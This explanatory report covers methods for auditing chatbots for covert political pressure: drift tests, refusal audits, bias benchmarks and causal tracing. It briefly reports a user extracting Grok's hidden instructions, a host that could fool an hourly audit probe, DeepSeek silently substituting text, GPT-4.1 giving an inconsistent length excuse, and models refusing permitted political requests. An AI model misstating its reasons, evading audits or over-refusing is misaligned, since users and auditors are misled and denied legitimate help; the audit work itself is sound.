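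Auditors often have a second language model grade the answers, but its maker may update it too, which can distort the scores without anyone noticing. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored and having the grading model rescore some of them at regular intervals. If its scores change, the grader has changed. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the grader, this check identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs.

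The best tests of late 2026 mostly address a different problem, in which companies secretly serve a cheaper model than the one their customers pay for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick repeatedly from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit costs less than five cents, and across 240 pairings of 16 models it usually detected the substitution. The reference fingerprint normally comes from the model's developer, but an auditor could equally use one saved from the same service a month earlier.

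API-TAIL, by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), can detect when a company swaps models for only some requests. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, corrects for differences that affect all the answers together, and counts the extreme cases that remain. When 10 percent of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same harmless differences between hosts, never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared them. The method suits an investigator who thinks a company has changed answers for a fraction of its users. However, the investigator needs the model's weights, so the method can't be used on closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

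These newer tests are meant to ignore harmless differences in how a company runs a model, and some of their designers count a system prompt among those differences. In *AgentProv* (2026), adding a system prompt of one blank space made model equality testing report a different model in three of five cases. The paper treats this as a weakness. But someone looking for covert pressure may hope to find an unannounced system prompt, so the older, more sensitive test could be the better choice for them. API-TAIL also flagged a host that openly added its own system prompt, in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones.

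### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A test at the 1 percent level is reasonable if it is run once, but an auditor who runs it every hour, or 8,760 times a year, will get about 88 false alarms from an unchanged endpoint. Across 189 endpoints, that is more than 16,000 false alarms a year. If each endpoint really changes less than once a year, as Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggests, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

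Hourly tests often share most of their data, since each new response replaces only the oldest one in the sample. The false alarms then come in clusters, which gives the auditor fewer separate episodes to investigate, but there are still 88 false alarms a year on average. Li tested the common industry practice of repeating a test at the 5 percent level after every new observation, and found that it raised a false alarm on 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, states the general rule that any such test, if repeated for long enough, will report a change in a stable model.

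An auditor can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or collect a second sample to confirm the first. Both reduce sensitivity. Suppose a test at the 1 percent level has an 80 percent chance of catching a certain change. The table shows what happens under stricter rules, assuming that the test statistic follows a normal curve:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per endpoint per year | Chance of catching the change | Responses needed to get back to 80% |
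|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.01 | 88 | 80% | No extra |
| p below 0.00011 | 1 | 33% | 1.9 times as many |
| p below 0.000011 | 0.1 | 17% | 2.3 times as many |
| p below 0.01, then again in a fresh sample | 0.9 | 64% | 1.25 times as many |

The confirmation sample makes better use of the auditor's requests than the stricter threshold. It reduces false alarms to about one a year while keeping nearly twice the sensitivity, because the auditor sends the extra requests only when there is already some reason for suspicion. The two samples have to be independent, and nobody can collect more responses from the old model after it has changed, so the auditor should set aside part of the original baseline for confirmations.

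These percentages apply to a single test, but if the change lasts, the auditor can test again. If each new test has a 33 percent chance of detecting the change, detection takes about three tests on average, provided the auditor keeps comparing new responses with the old baseline. If the auditor compares each day's responses only with those from the day before, the change soon affects both samples and the test can no longer detect it.

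Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict rule for their live logprob monitoring. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example above, with an S of 0.15, would not have been reported. The 37 reported changes are therefore probably an undercount, and the live monitoring was less sensitive than the method was on the benchmark. For border inputs, the team reported a change only if the responses stayed different for at least four days. This rule would catch a company that altered its answers for the two weeks before an election, but would miss a change that lasted only a weekend.

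The gambler's method instead avoids the problem by applying its 5 percent limit to the entire monitoring period rather than to each test, so an auditor can look every hour for years without exceeding it. Its alarms usually come later, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. In Farran's experiments, the delay was much longer when the change affected only part of the data.

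Choosing better questions can save some of that time. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) audited a language model's API with a betting test that picked each prompt based on the answers so far, which cut the number of queries by up to 61 percent. The test keeps its false-alarm guarantee because the auditor still fixes the bet before seeing the next answer.

### Harmless changes and narrow ones

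Even with these measures, an alarm by itself is very weak evidence of pressure, because a real change can have an innocent cause. A company that installs new chips or faster software may shift the probabilities slightly, and the test will correctly report a change unrelated to anyone's opinions. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had altered how the model's output is converted to text. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot distinguish a new model from a new setting or an added search tool.

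Access is another obstacle. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned logprobs, and a company can withdraw that access at any time. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which made the one-token test more expensive there. A company that wanted to hide a change could also recognize the prompt "x" arriving every hour and keep returning the old response. Longer and more varied prompts would make this harder. Audits may also carry legal risk, since the terms of service of six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

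The most serious limit for political questions is that a neutral prompt can miss a change confined to one topic. Whether it does depends on which part of the deployed model someone altered. Fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout the model, so even training only on election questions would probably affect the response to "x". An extra sentence in the system prompt probably would too. But a filter that blocks questions about the 2020 election or a list of banned news sites would leave the response to "x" unchanged. The API may also run without the consumer app's instructions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Grok 4's answers shifted on the web while its API scores stayed the same.

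The auditor therefore has to ask political questions as well and test each topic separately. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20 percent of a varied set of questions, and 5 percent of the questions are about elections. If refusals on the election questions jump from 20 to 60 percent, the overall rate rises only to 22 percent. By the formula used earlier for advertising, detecting the overall rise takes about 6,500 answers in each period, while detecting the jump takes about 20 answers to election questions in each period. In an experiment by Li, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them.

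Testing topics separately brings back the false-alarm problem on a smaller scale, because each of 20 tests can produce a false alarm by chance. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm limit among the 20 topics raises the number of answers needed per topic from about 20 to about 37. That is still only around 750 answers in total for each period.

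## Measuring how answers on political topics shift

Once auditors know that a chatbot's answers on a topic have changed, they still have to find out which way the answers moved. They usually send prompts that are identical except for the person or side named, then record how often the chatbot refuses each version and which side it takes.

### A matched-prompt audit

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the topics before looking at any answers. If an auditor tests 421 topics at the 5 percent level, about 21 will seem to have moved even when nothing has changed, and picking the interesting ones afterwards hides this.
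2. Write each prompt as a template with one blank, and fill the blank with every person, party or country in turn.
3. Send each version several times, always in a new conversation. Mix the versions in random order, so that an update halfway through affects all sides equally.
4. Score refusals and stance separately.
5. Have people score a random sample of the answers without seeing the automatic scores, then compare the two.
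6. Save every prompt and answer in full, with the date, model version, settings and scoring rules.

It helps to take the topics from someone else's list. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. For a report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, two Princeton researchers drew 50 headlines at random from 30 news sites popular in the United States and had language models turn them into 264 opinion questions.

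The matching in step 2 can expose a false explanation for a refusal. In the tests for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about China's president, Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it said it could not critique Xi "or any other political leader" for a protest. Yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Someone who had asked only about Xi might have believed that it refused such requests for every leader.

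No match is perfect. Xi governs a country and Charles does not, so a model might reasonably treat them differently. This matters less when the auditor is looking for a change between March and April, because the differences between the two men stay the same.

Refusals and stance need separate scores because a model can accept a request and then do the opposite. The Princeton researchers asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each question. None of them refused, so counting only refusals would have shown no difference between the models. But when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 wrote one arguing "yes" 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for Grok 4 and 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

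The researchers used GPT-4o to score stance, and its labels matched people's 89 percent of the time. Scoring errors probably don't explain the 22 percent, because the same scorer found very few reversals in Gemini's posts. But some of the reversals are hardly political. One question was whether event organizers should prioritize safety, and DeepSeek would not argue against doing so.

### AI Watchman

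Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a public system that repeatedly tests the same material. They took 401 topics from Pew, added 20 that are heavily censored in China, and collected up to ten Wikipedia articles for each topic. This produced 3,121 different pages, which they also translated into Chinese. They used the same version of each page throughout so that later edits could not affect the results.

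Every two weeks, the system sends each page to the models with the instruction "repeat after me:" and checks whether they comply. DeepSeek gets the pages in both languages. Once a week, the system also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags harmful text. The rates below are from summer 2025. "Inconsistent" pages are those that the same model or filter refused in some rounds and accepted in others.

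| System | Refused, all pages | Refused, topics sensitive in China | Inconsistent pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |

Asking a model to repeat a text makes scoring easy because the correct output is known exactly. Wikipedia's neutral tone also makes it less likely that a model is objecting to the style. But the test measures only whether a model will reproduce a text about abortion, not what it would tell someone who asked about abortion.

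Even a simple refusal rate needs careful interpretation. GPT-4.1 cited the article's length in 69.8 percent of its refusals, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models' refusal rates fall to between 1.1 and 1.2 percent, and the difference between them almost disappears. But an auditor can't simply discard refusals that mention length, because GPT-4.1 gave that reason for the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China even though it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

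The system recognizes refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't repeat". The researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5, because it worded its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that the old list would have missed some. The lists also miss cases where a model substitutes a different text without saying so. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", which the system did not count as a refusal.

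### Single audits and continuous monitoring

In their August 2026 article, Metaxa (one of AI Watchman's creators) and Engler argue that researchers should monitor chatbots continuously, because one-off audits miss too much. They sum up the difficulties described earlier as "DEEP": chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in other software, and personalized. The lack of old answers also limits later research. For example, a political scientist studying whether chatbots affected an election needs a record of what the chatbots told voters at the time.

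In September 2025, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion. Refusals returned to their earlier level a week later, so an audit in August or October would have missed the change. A four-month monitoring project also caught sudden changes in answers about the 2024 US presidential election a few months before the vote.

This is a strong argument when the subject is covert pressure. However, random variation can also produce a rise that disappears within a week, so monitoring needs enough data to distinguish a real change from chance, which is expensive. Dai and colleagues estimated that testing GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek weekly would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, with each page sent once. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. At the same prices, 20 repeats would cost more than $220,000 a year.

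A single audit can include more repeats and more human scoring. A sensible compromise would be to run a small round every week or two and a much more thorough one every few months. The thorough rounds have to start before anyone suspects a shift. After the abortion refusals rose, for example, Dai and colleagues could send the same prompts to the current model 100 times, but they could no longer send them to the August version.

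### How many answers an auditor needs

AI Watchman's refusal rates are low, and small changes in low rates are hard to see. By the formula used earlier for advertising, detecting a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140 independent responses in each period.

As in the advertising test, repeats of one prompt don't count as independent responses, because each prompt has its own chance of a refusal. The reruns by Dai and colleagues show how much this chance can vary:

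| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | 100 |
| "Abortion" | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" | 0 |

Statisticians use a correlation, r, to measure how alike the repeats of a prompt are. It is 0 if every prompt has the same chance of a refusal, and 1 if the model either always or never refuses each prompt. If an auditor collects N responses by sending each prompt m times, they are worth about

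N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent responses.

The next table applies this to four ways of collecting 1,140 responses:

| Prompts × repeats | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,140 × 1 | 1,140 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 114 × 10 | 407 | 207 | 125 |
| 57 × 20 | 238 | 109 | 63 |
| 10 × 114 | 48 | 20 | 11 |

With 20 repeats per prompt and an r of 0.5, the auditor would need almost 12,000 responses to match the precision of 1,140 different prompts asked once each. Repeats are still useful for finding out how a model treats one particular prompt, and Metaxa and Engler's recommendation suits that purpose. Even then, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for a prompt that the model refuses half the time.

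Using the same prompts in both periods makes the comparison more efficient. The auditor can ignore prompts whose result stayed the same and look only at those that switched. If the chatbot's underlying behavior hasn't changed, about as many prompts should switch from answered to refused as from refused to answered.

AI Watchman has plenty of pages for detecting a change across all topics, but very few for detecting one within a single topic. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent. A topic has at most ten pages, so the model refused at most four more pages than before. If four pages switch by chance, they will all switch in the same direction one time in eight. With 421 topics and a model as inconsistent as GPT-4.1, a few jumps like this are likely even if the company has changed nothing. The same jump would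 be stronger evidence of a change by the company if it occurred on DeepSeek, which rarely switched between answering and refusing the same page.

The reruns make the evidence on abortion stronger. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the "Abortion" page in 88 of 100 reruns, although it had not refused that page before. If it had always been that likely to refuse, it would have had only a 12 percent chance of answering in any one earlier round. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on the subject had probably increased, though they could only speculate about why. The reruns covered only three pages on abortion, so testing new prompts about it would have been a further check.

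### The Oversight Board's study of ten models

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models are more reluctant to criticize governments that punish criticism. It compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

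The board used seven prompt templates. Two were requests for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three were yes-or-no opinion questions, and two were requests to justify violence or joke about it. The board sent every version five times to each of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

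| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a 45 percent refusal rate for critical material about China. The board sent every request from Australia, where such a flyer is legal.

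The averages hide large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write critical material. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30 percent of those about restrictive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 and 59 percent. (The board's text and one of its tables disagree about the separate rates for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models.)

The board had thousands of responses but only ten places, so the problem with repeats arises here too. Its statistical model accounted for this by giving each place, model and target its own refusal rate. The odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. Refusals were clearly more likely for restrictive places, but ten places are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

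Taiwan does not fit the pattern because it has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent of those about the other four permissive places. Local speech laws cannot explain this. The models may have learned to avoid subjects that are sensitive in China, or disputed subjects in general.

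When the models gave an opinion, they were less likely to say that people should support a restrictive government, but more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against it. Of 232 responses advising against protest in restrictive places, 57 percent mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent of 145 for permissive places. So many of these answers were probably warnings about safety, and an auditor who scored them all as support for the government would misread them.

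The opinion results are also statistically weaker. Their p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, and neither would be significant if the board had divided the usual 5 percent threshold among the six comparisons it reports. The result for flyers and limericks would still be significant by a wide margin. Less statistical caution is needed for DeepSeek V3's opinions about China, since all 60 favored the authorities.

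To score refusals, the board trained seven automatic classifiers, one for each template, on 1,090 hand-labeled responses. It then tested them against human judgments of 390 other responses. Two people read each response independently and almost always agreed. The classifiers were 97 percent accurate, missing five refusals and wrongly reporting five.

That is good enough to compare 14 with 34 percent, but it would be less reliable at AI Watchman's much lower rates. With the same error rates, a true rise from 2 to 4 percent would look like a rise from 4.6 to 6.5 percent, because about half of the reported refusals would be mistakes. To detect the change, the auditor would need about 2,280 independent responses in each period instead of 1,140.

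The board tested models through cloud services with the optional safety filters turned off, so the results do not show what users of ChatGPT or the Gemini app would have seen. It asked only in English and used few templates. It also tested the models only once, so the study shows a difference between places, not a change over time.

The board says it cannot determine what caused the difference. The models may have learned the reluctance from their training data, or companies may have introduced it in post-training or through deliberate restrictions. Some refusals mentioned local law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king, but the board does not treat a model's explanation as reliable evidence of why it refused.

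### Comparing one model with a reference group

An auditor without earlier answers from a model can compare it with competitors' models instead. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Arbabi and Kerschbaum put the same questions to a suspect model and a group of other companies' models, then measured in two ways how far the suspect's answers were from the rest.

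The first uses an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, the auditor averages the distances between the suspect's answer and each other model's answer, then averages the results over all the questions. The suspect stands out if it is significantly farther from the other models than they typically are from one another.

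The second uses a language model as a judge to score every answer from 1 (neutral) to 10 (outright censorship or refusal). For each question, the auditor subtracts the median score of the other models from the suspect model's score. If the suspect model scores 8 and the others have a median of 2, the difference is 6. The suspect model's overall result is the median of these differences across all questions.

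Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared eight models and services on 100 questions about China, 100 about the United States and 50 about Meta:

| Suspect and subject | Suspect's average distance | Others' average distance | Excess on the judge's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, China | 0.056 | 0.023 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, United States | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 |
| Meta AI chatbot, Meta | 0.052 | 0.027 | 2.75 |

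DeepSeek-R1 stood out on questions about China when it ran on DeepSeek's own service, but not when Amazon hosted it. Likewise, the Meta AI chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, while the open version of Llama 4 did not. These pairs are especially useful because they suggest that the difference comes from how the company deploys the model rather than from the underlying model.

The distance measure can also react to style. On the questions about the United States, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Meta AI chatbot, but the judge found nothing unusual about either. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore recommend screening with the distance measure first and confirming the results with the judge.

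The method fails if all the models in the group have the same bias. Suppose all eight start giving evasive answers about a subject and score 7. Each model's difference from the others is then 0, so none stands out. If seven become evasive and the eighth keeps answering frankly and scores 2, its difference is −5. The judge-based test ignores negative differences, but the distance measure may flag the frank model as the outlier.

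The researchers suggest treating each model in turn as the suspect to find out whether any of them is unusual. They acknowledge that this cannot reveal a bias all the models share. Most of their comparison models came from Western companies, and they note that a different set of models could give different results.

Models from different companies could realistically share a bias when officials approach several companies at once, as Missouri's attorney general did in letters to four of them. The auditor then needs to compare the models with something other than each other. Each model's saved earlier answers are the best comparison, because they would show whether all the models shifted in the same month. A downloaded open-weight model is also useful, since no company can alter the auditor's copy.

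### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias within five weeks of each other in late 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test during the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing alone does not show that the campaign prompted the test, and Anthropic had been publishing bias assessments since February 2025, five months before the administration's executive order.

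| | OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) | Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 on 100 topics, with five political slants for each | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with one prompt from each side |
| Standard | Objectivity | Even-handedness |
| What the grader looks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equally good help for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals |
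| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Left out | Answers that use web search | Most politics outside the US, and longer conversations |

Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66. It did not rank its own models first, which is mildly reassuring. But it ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and ran Gemini and GPT-5 without them, and it had found that system prompts can noticeably affect the result. This could partly explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

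Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92 percent of individual judgments about even-handedness, compared with 85 percent agreement among people in a similar exercise. This shows that the models grade consistently, but they could still share the same mistakes. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

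OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones, and that emotionally charged liberal prompts led to more bias in its models' answers than charged conservative ones. It also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

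Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions, as results from Anthropic and the Oversight Board show. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of its prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3 percent. The board tested the same two models on flyers and limericks and found refusal rates many times higher. It also used a different system prompt and counted a flyer that failed to criticize its target as a refusal. The subjects differed too, and a test that concentrates on US politics would not reveal that a model avoids criticizing the Thai king.

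### What counts as neutral

The developers' tests use different standards because people disagree about what a neutral chatbot would do. Some want each answer to present both sides. Others want answers to be accurate, even when the facts favor one side. A third group wants a conservative and a liberal who make the same kind of request to get equally good help.

Anthropic's main score measures equal treatment, and its score for opposing views measures balance. OpenAI calls its standard objectivity, but one of the faults it penalizes is one-sided coverage, which is a failure of balance. Neither company scores accuracy separately, although both say they want accurate answers. According to Metaxa and Engler, Meta also aims for balance, and a Washington Post analysis found Google taking a "both sides" approach.

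Metaxa and Engler doubt that political neutrality always serves the public. They argue that misinformation is more common in right-leaning political discussion, and they cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If they are right, a company that removes the lean could make its model less accurate. The strongest reply is that many political questions concern values, and facts cannot settle them. One example is how a country should weigh border security against the needs of asylum seekers.

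Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test, because the auditor doesn't have to decide who is right. But the test depends on choosing fair pairs of prompts. If one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other asks for evidence that they don't, a model that helps both users equally well will mislead one of them.

An auditor looking for covert pressure does not have to settle this dispute, because they can measure a change without deciding what the ideal answer would be. But they should choose the measures in advance and report each one separately, because the same change can look good on one and bad on another. If a chatbot stops saying that the 2020 US election had no widespread fraud and starts saying that opinions differ, its score for balance goes up and its score for accuracy goes down. Its score for equal treatment may not change if it is just as vague about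 false claims from Democrats.

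## Tracing a change to its cause

An auditor who knows that a chatbot's answers changed, and in which direction, still has to find out why. Six explanations cover most cases. The auditor can test each one by checking its predictions, although some predictions overlap.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | What the auditor should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Outside pressure | A narrow change on a subject the outside party cares about, in the direction it wanted, after it contacted the company |
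| The company's own policy | A change that may be just as narrow, but often covers all sides of a subject and several of the company's products |
| Anticipation of pressure | The same answers as under pressure, often after a public signal such as a new law, but no request in the company's records |
| New source material | A change that disappears when web search is off, with new pages among the citations |
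| A general model update | Changes in style and on many unrelated topics at the same time |
| Chance | A change that disappears when the auditor asks again |

The last three are the easiest to rule out, because the auditor can repeat the questions, ask about other topics and turn off search. The first three can produce identical answers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how anticipation works. AI companies depend on the US executive branch for contracts, export licences and antitrust decisions, so they learn to guess what officials would like without being asked. No test of a chatbot can distinguish anticipation from pressure, because the only difference is whether somebody contacted the company.

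More than one explanation can apply to the same change. A company might already be planning an update when an official calls and persuades it to include one more topic.

### Finding where the change was made

Comparing different ways of reaching the same chatbot can show which part of it changed. Suppose a chatbot starts refusing questions about a border dispute. The auditor asks the questions through the API and in the consumer app, with search on and off, and compares the refusal rates with those from a month earlier. The numbers here are invented:

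| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| API | 10% → 10% | 10% → 12% |
| Consumer app | 10% → 38% | 10% → 41% |

The API's answers barely changed, so the model and the web pages are probably the same as before. The company most likely changed a system prompt or filter that only the app uses. If refusals had risen only with search on, the auditor would examine the retrieved pages instead. A rise in both the app and the API, with and without search, would suggest a change to the model itself or to a filter they share. The comparison works only if the app and the API run the same model, which companies often don't confirm.

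The auditor can then repeat the app test in other countries and on other types of account. Search should stay off, since search tools may return different pages in different countries. A rise only in Turkey would suggest a local law or request. A rise only on free accounts is harder to interpret, because free users may have a different model or the company may be trying a change on some users first.

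The New York Times used a similar method on Grok. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through its API. They added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times to isolate the instructions' effect on the answers. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). The Decoder reports that a business version called "Unprompted Grok" gave more neutral answers than the public one on X, which also suggests that the instructions were the cause.

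Without records like xAI's old prompts, such comparisons can narrow down the location but not prove it. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short mathematical argument for this. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe a regulation with the word "safeguards" or the word "burdens", and a company wants the split to be 80 to 20. It could retrain the model. It could also leave the model alone and adjust the two words' scores each time the model answers, adding

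ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.47 to "safeguards" and ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ −0.92 to "burdens".

Both methods give users identical probabilities, so users couldn't tell which one the company used, however many answers to that question they collected. Camargo offers no evidence that any major company secretly adjusts scores in this way, and acknowledges that open weights or published documentation would make the cause easier to find.

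### Controls for timing

A change often attracts suspicion because it happened in the same week as a political event. Topics and companies that the event should not have affected can serve as controls.

Suppose that in the week of a vote, a chatbot's refusals of questions about medication abortion rise from 5 to 25 percent, while its refusals of questions about other prescription drugs rise from 5 to 9 percent. A rival company's chatbot goes from 5 to 7 percent on abortion and stays at 5 percent on other drugs. The first chatbot's refusal rate rose 16 points more on abortion than on other drugs, and the rival's rose 2 points more. The difference of 14 points is specific to the first company and to abortion. Neither a general tightening of medical advice nor news that affected every chatbot would explain it. But the company could still have made its own decision about abortion, without outside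 pressure.

The control topics should resemble the affected one. Football questions would be a poor control here, because a new rule about drug dosages would not affect them. Rival models are poor controls if officials contacted several companies at once. An auditor who suspects this should report the result with and without the subtraction.

The auditor should also calculate the same difference for many other topics and weeks. If one in ten of these comparisons shows a 14-point jump, the jump is unremarkable. Writing down in advance which events would count as a match also helps. Relevant political events happen nearly every week, so almost any change could otherwise be matched to one.

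### The Israel and abortion episodes

AI Watchman recorded two changes in 2025 that coincided with political events. New source material probably did not cause either change, because the system prompts models to repeat fixed copies of Wikipedia pages.

The first was the jump in GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" in late August. Dai and colleagues note that ceasefire negotiations were in the news and that the timing could suggest a response to outside pressure. The timing is weak evidence, since the war in Gaza had been in the news for almost two years.

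The controls give mixed evidence. GPT-4.1's refusals on related topics stayed fairly steady, which is evidence against a general update. But refusals by GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation endpoint did not rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model. That is possible, but GPT-4.1 would have been an odd choice for influencing the public, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7.

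Chauvin and colleagues were recording GPT-4.1's logprobs in August 2025 and found no change on any OpenAI endpoint. If their monitoring covered late August, this is some evidence that OpenAI did not retrain the model itself, but it is not evidence against a filter on a single topic.

Chance is probably the best explanation for the Israel episode, because so few pages switched and GPT-4.1 was so inconsistent. An investigator would first check whether the new refusals cited the length of the text, as most of that model's refusals did. On August 15 the researchers had begun retrying such refusals with a shortened text. This change should have lowered the refusal rate, so it does not explain the rise, but it makes comparisons with July unreliable.

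The abortion episode is harder to dismiss. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later. Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and passed it on September 3.

GPT-5 newly refused two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing procedural details and dosages. Both could have switched by chance. If GPT-5's 62 inconsistent pages were scattered at random, about seven of the 421 topics would contain at least two of them, though both pages would also have to switch in the same round. The researchers ran their 100 repeats on GPT-4.1, so the results support a real change in that model but provide little evidence about GPT-5.

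The link to Texas is weak. AI Watchman dates each answer by when its batch finished, and a full round takes about ten days, so GPT-5 may have refused the pages in late August. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion", "Abortion" and "Abortion in the United States", but "Medical abortion", the page closest to the bill's subject, is not on the list. GPT-5's refusals also ended within about a week, although a company worried about being sued would have had more reason to keep them after the bill passed.

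Different evidence would test each explanation:

- Chance: repeats of both pages on GPT-5 during that week.
- A general medical rule: pages with dosages for unrelated drugs. If GPT-5 began refusing those too, the Texas bill would be unnecessary as an explanation.
- Concern about Texas law: the same questions asked in the ChatGPT app from Texas and from other states.
- Company policy or outside pressure: OpenAI's record of changes to both models, and its correspondence from August and September.

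Only the last of these could show that anyone contacted OpenAI.

### Grok's altered instructions in 2025

In Grok's case, part of the cause became public. In February 2025, users noticed that the chatbot was avoiding sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. One X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print all the instructions it was following (eWeek). These included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

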